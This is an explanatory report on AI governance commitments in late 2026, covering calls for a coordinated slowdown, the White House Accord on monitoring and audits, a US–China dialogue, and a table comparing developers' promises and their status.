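On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down together. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should control its pace and also promised to admit evaluators. Three days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Anthropic and OpenAI had therefore promised only the step that each could take without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators would learn a great deal about a company's AI, but they would share power only if they could also stop the company from using it.

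On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is one page long and voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have an independent committee of each board review the results. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the US government was considering giving the accord legal force.

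A month later the accord still had no formal means of enforcement, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies for possibly deceptive practices, might be able to act against a signatory that publicly promised audits and did not carry them out. That would punish a false statement, but it would not stop a company from openly withdrawing from the accord.

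Officials and the companies set the first deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date too. These terms could make AI safer, but they would let each company keep whatever lead it had, and they do not limit how fast it may advance or how far ahead it may get. The published terms give the auditors and committees no duty to the public or to other countries.

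The United States and China have made even looser promises. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in late September they agreed to hold talks by November, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would cover how to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Bessent later said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

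| Promise | What it offers | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit caps | Profits above the caps go to a nonprofit | Shared benefits | Replaced by a shareholding in 2025 |
| Windfall Clause | Part of any enormous profits | Shared benefits | No leading developer known to have signed |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | A halt if safeguards are inadequate | Caution | Removed in February 2026 |
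| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Independent scrutiny | Caution, unless they can stop a project | Promised in September 2026 |
| White House accord | Monitoring, audits and board reviews | Caution | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and warnings of incidents | Caution | Understanding on military decisions, not in writing |

The dialogue could still be useful. Patell and Guest put little trust in diplomatic assurances but think regular meetings let governments negotiate and monitor stronger commitments. The two countries are still competing for the lead. The United States restricts China's access to its most advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Neither government has publicly offered the other a share of what it might gain from AI.
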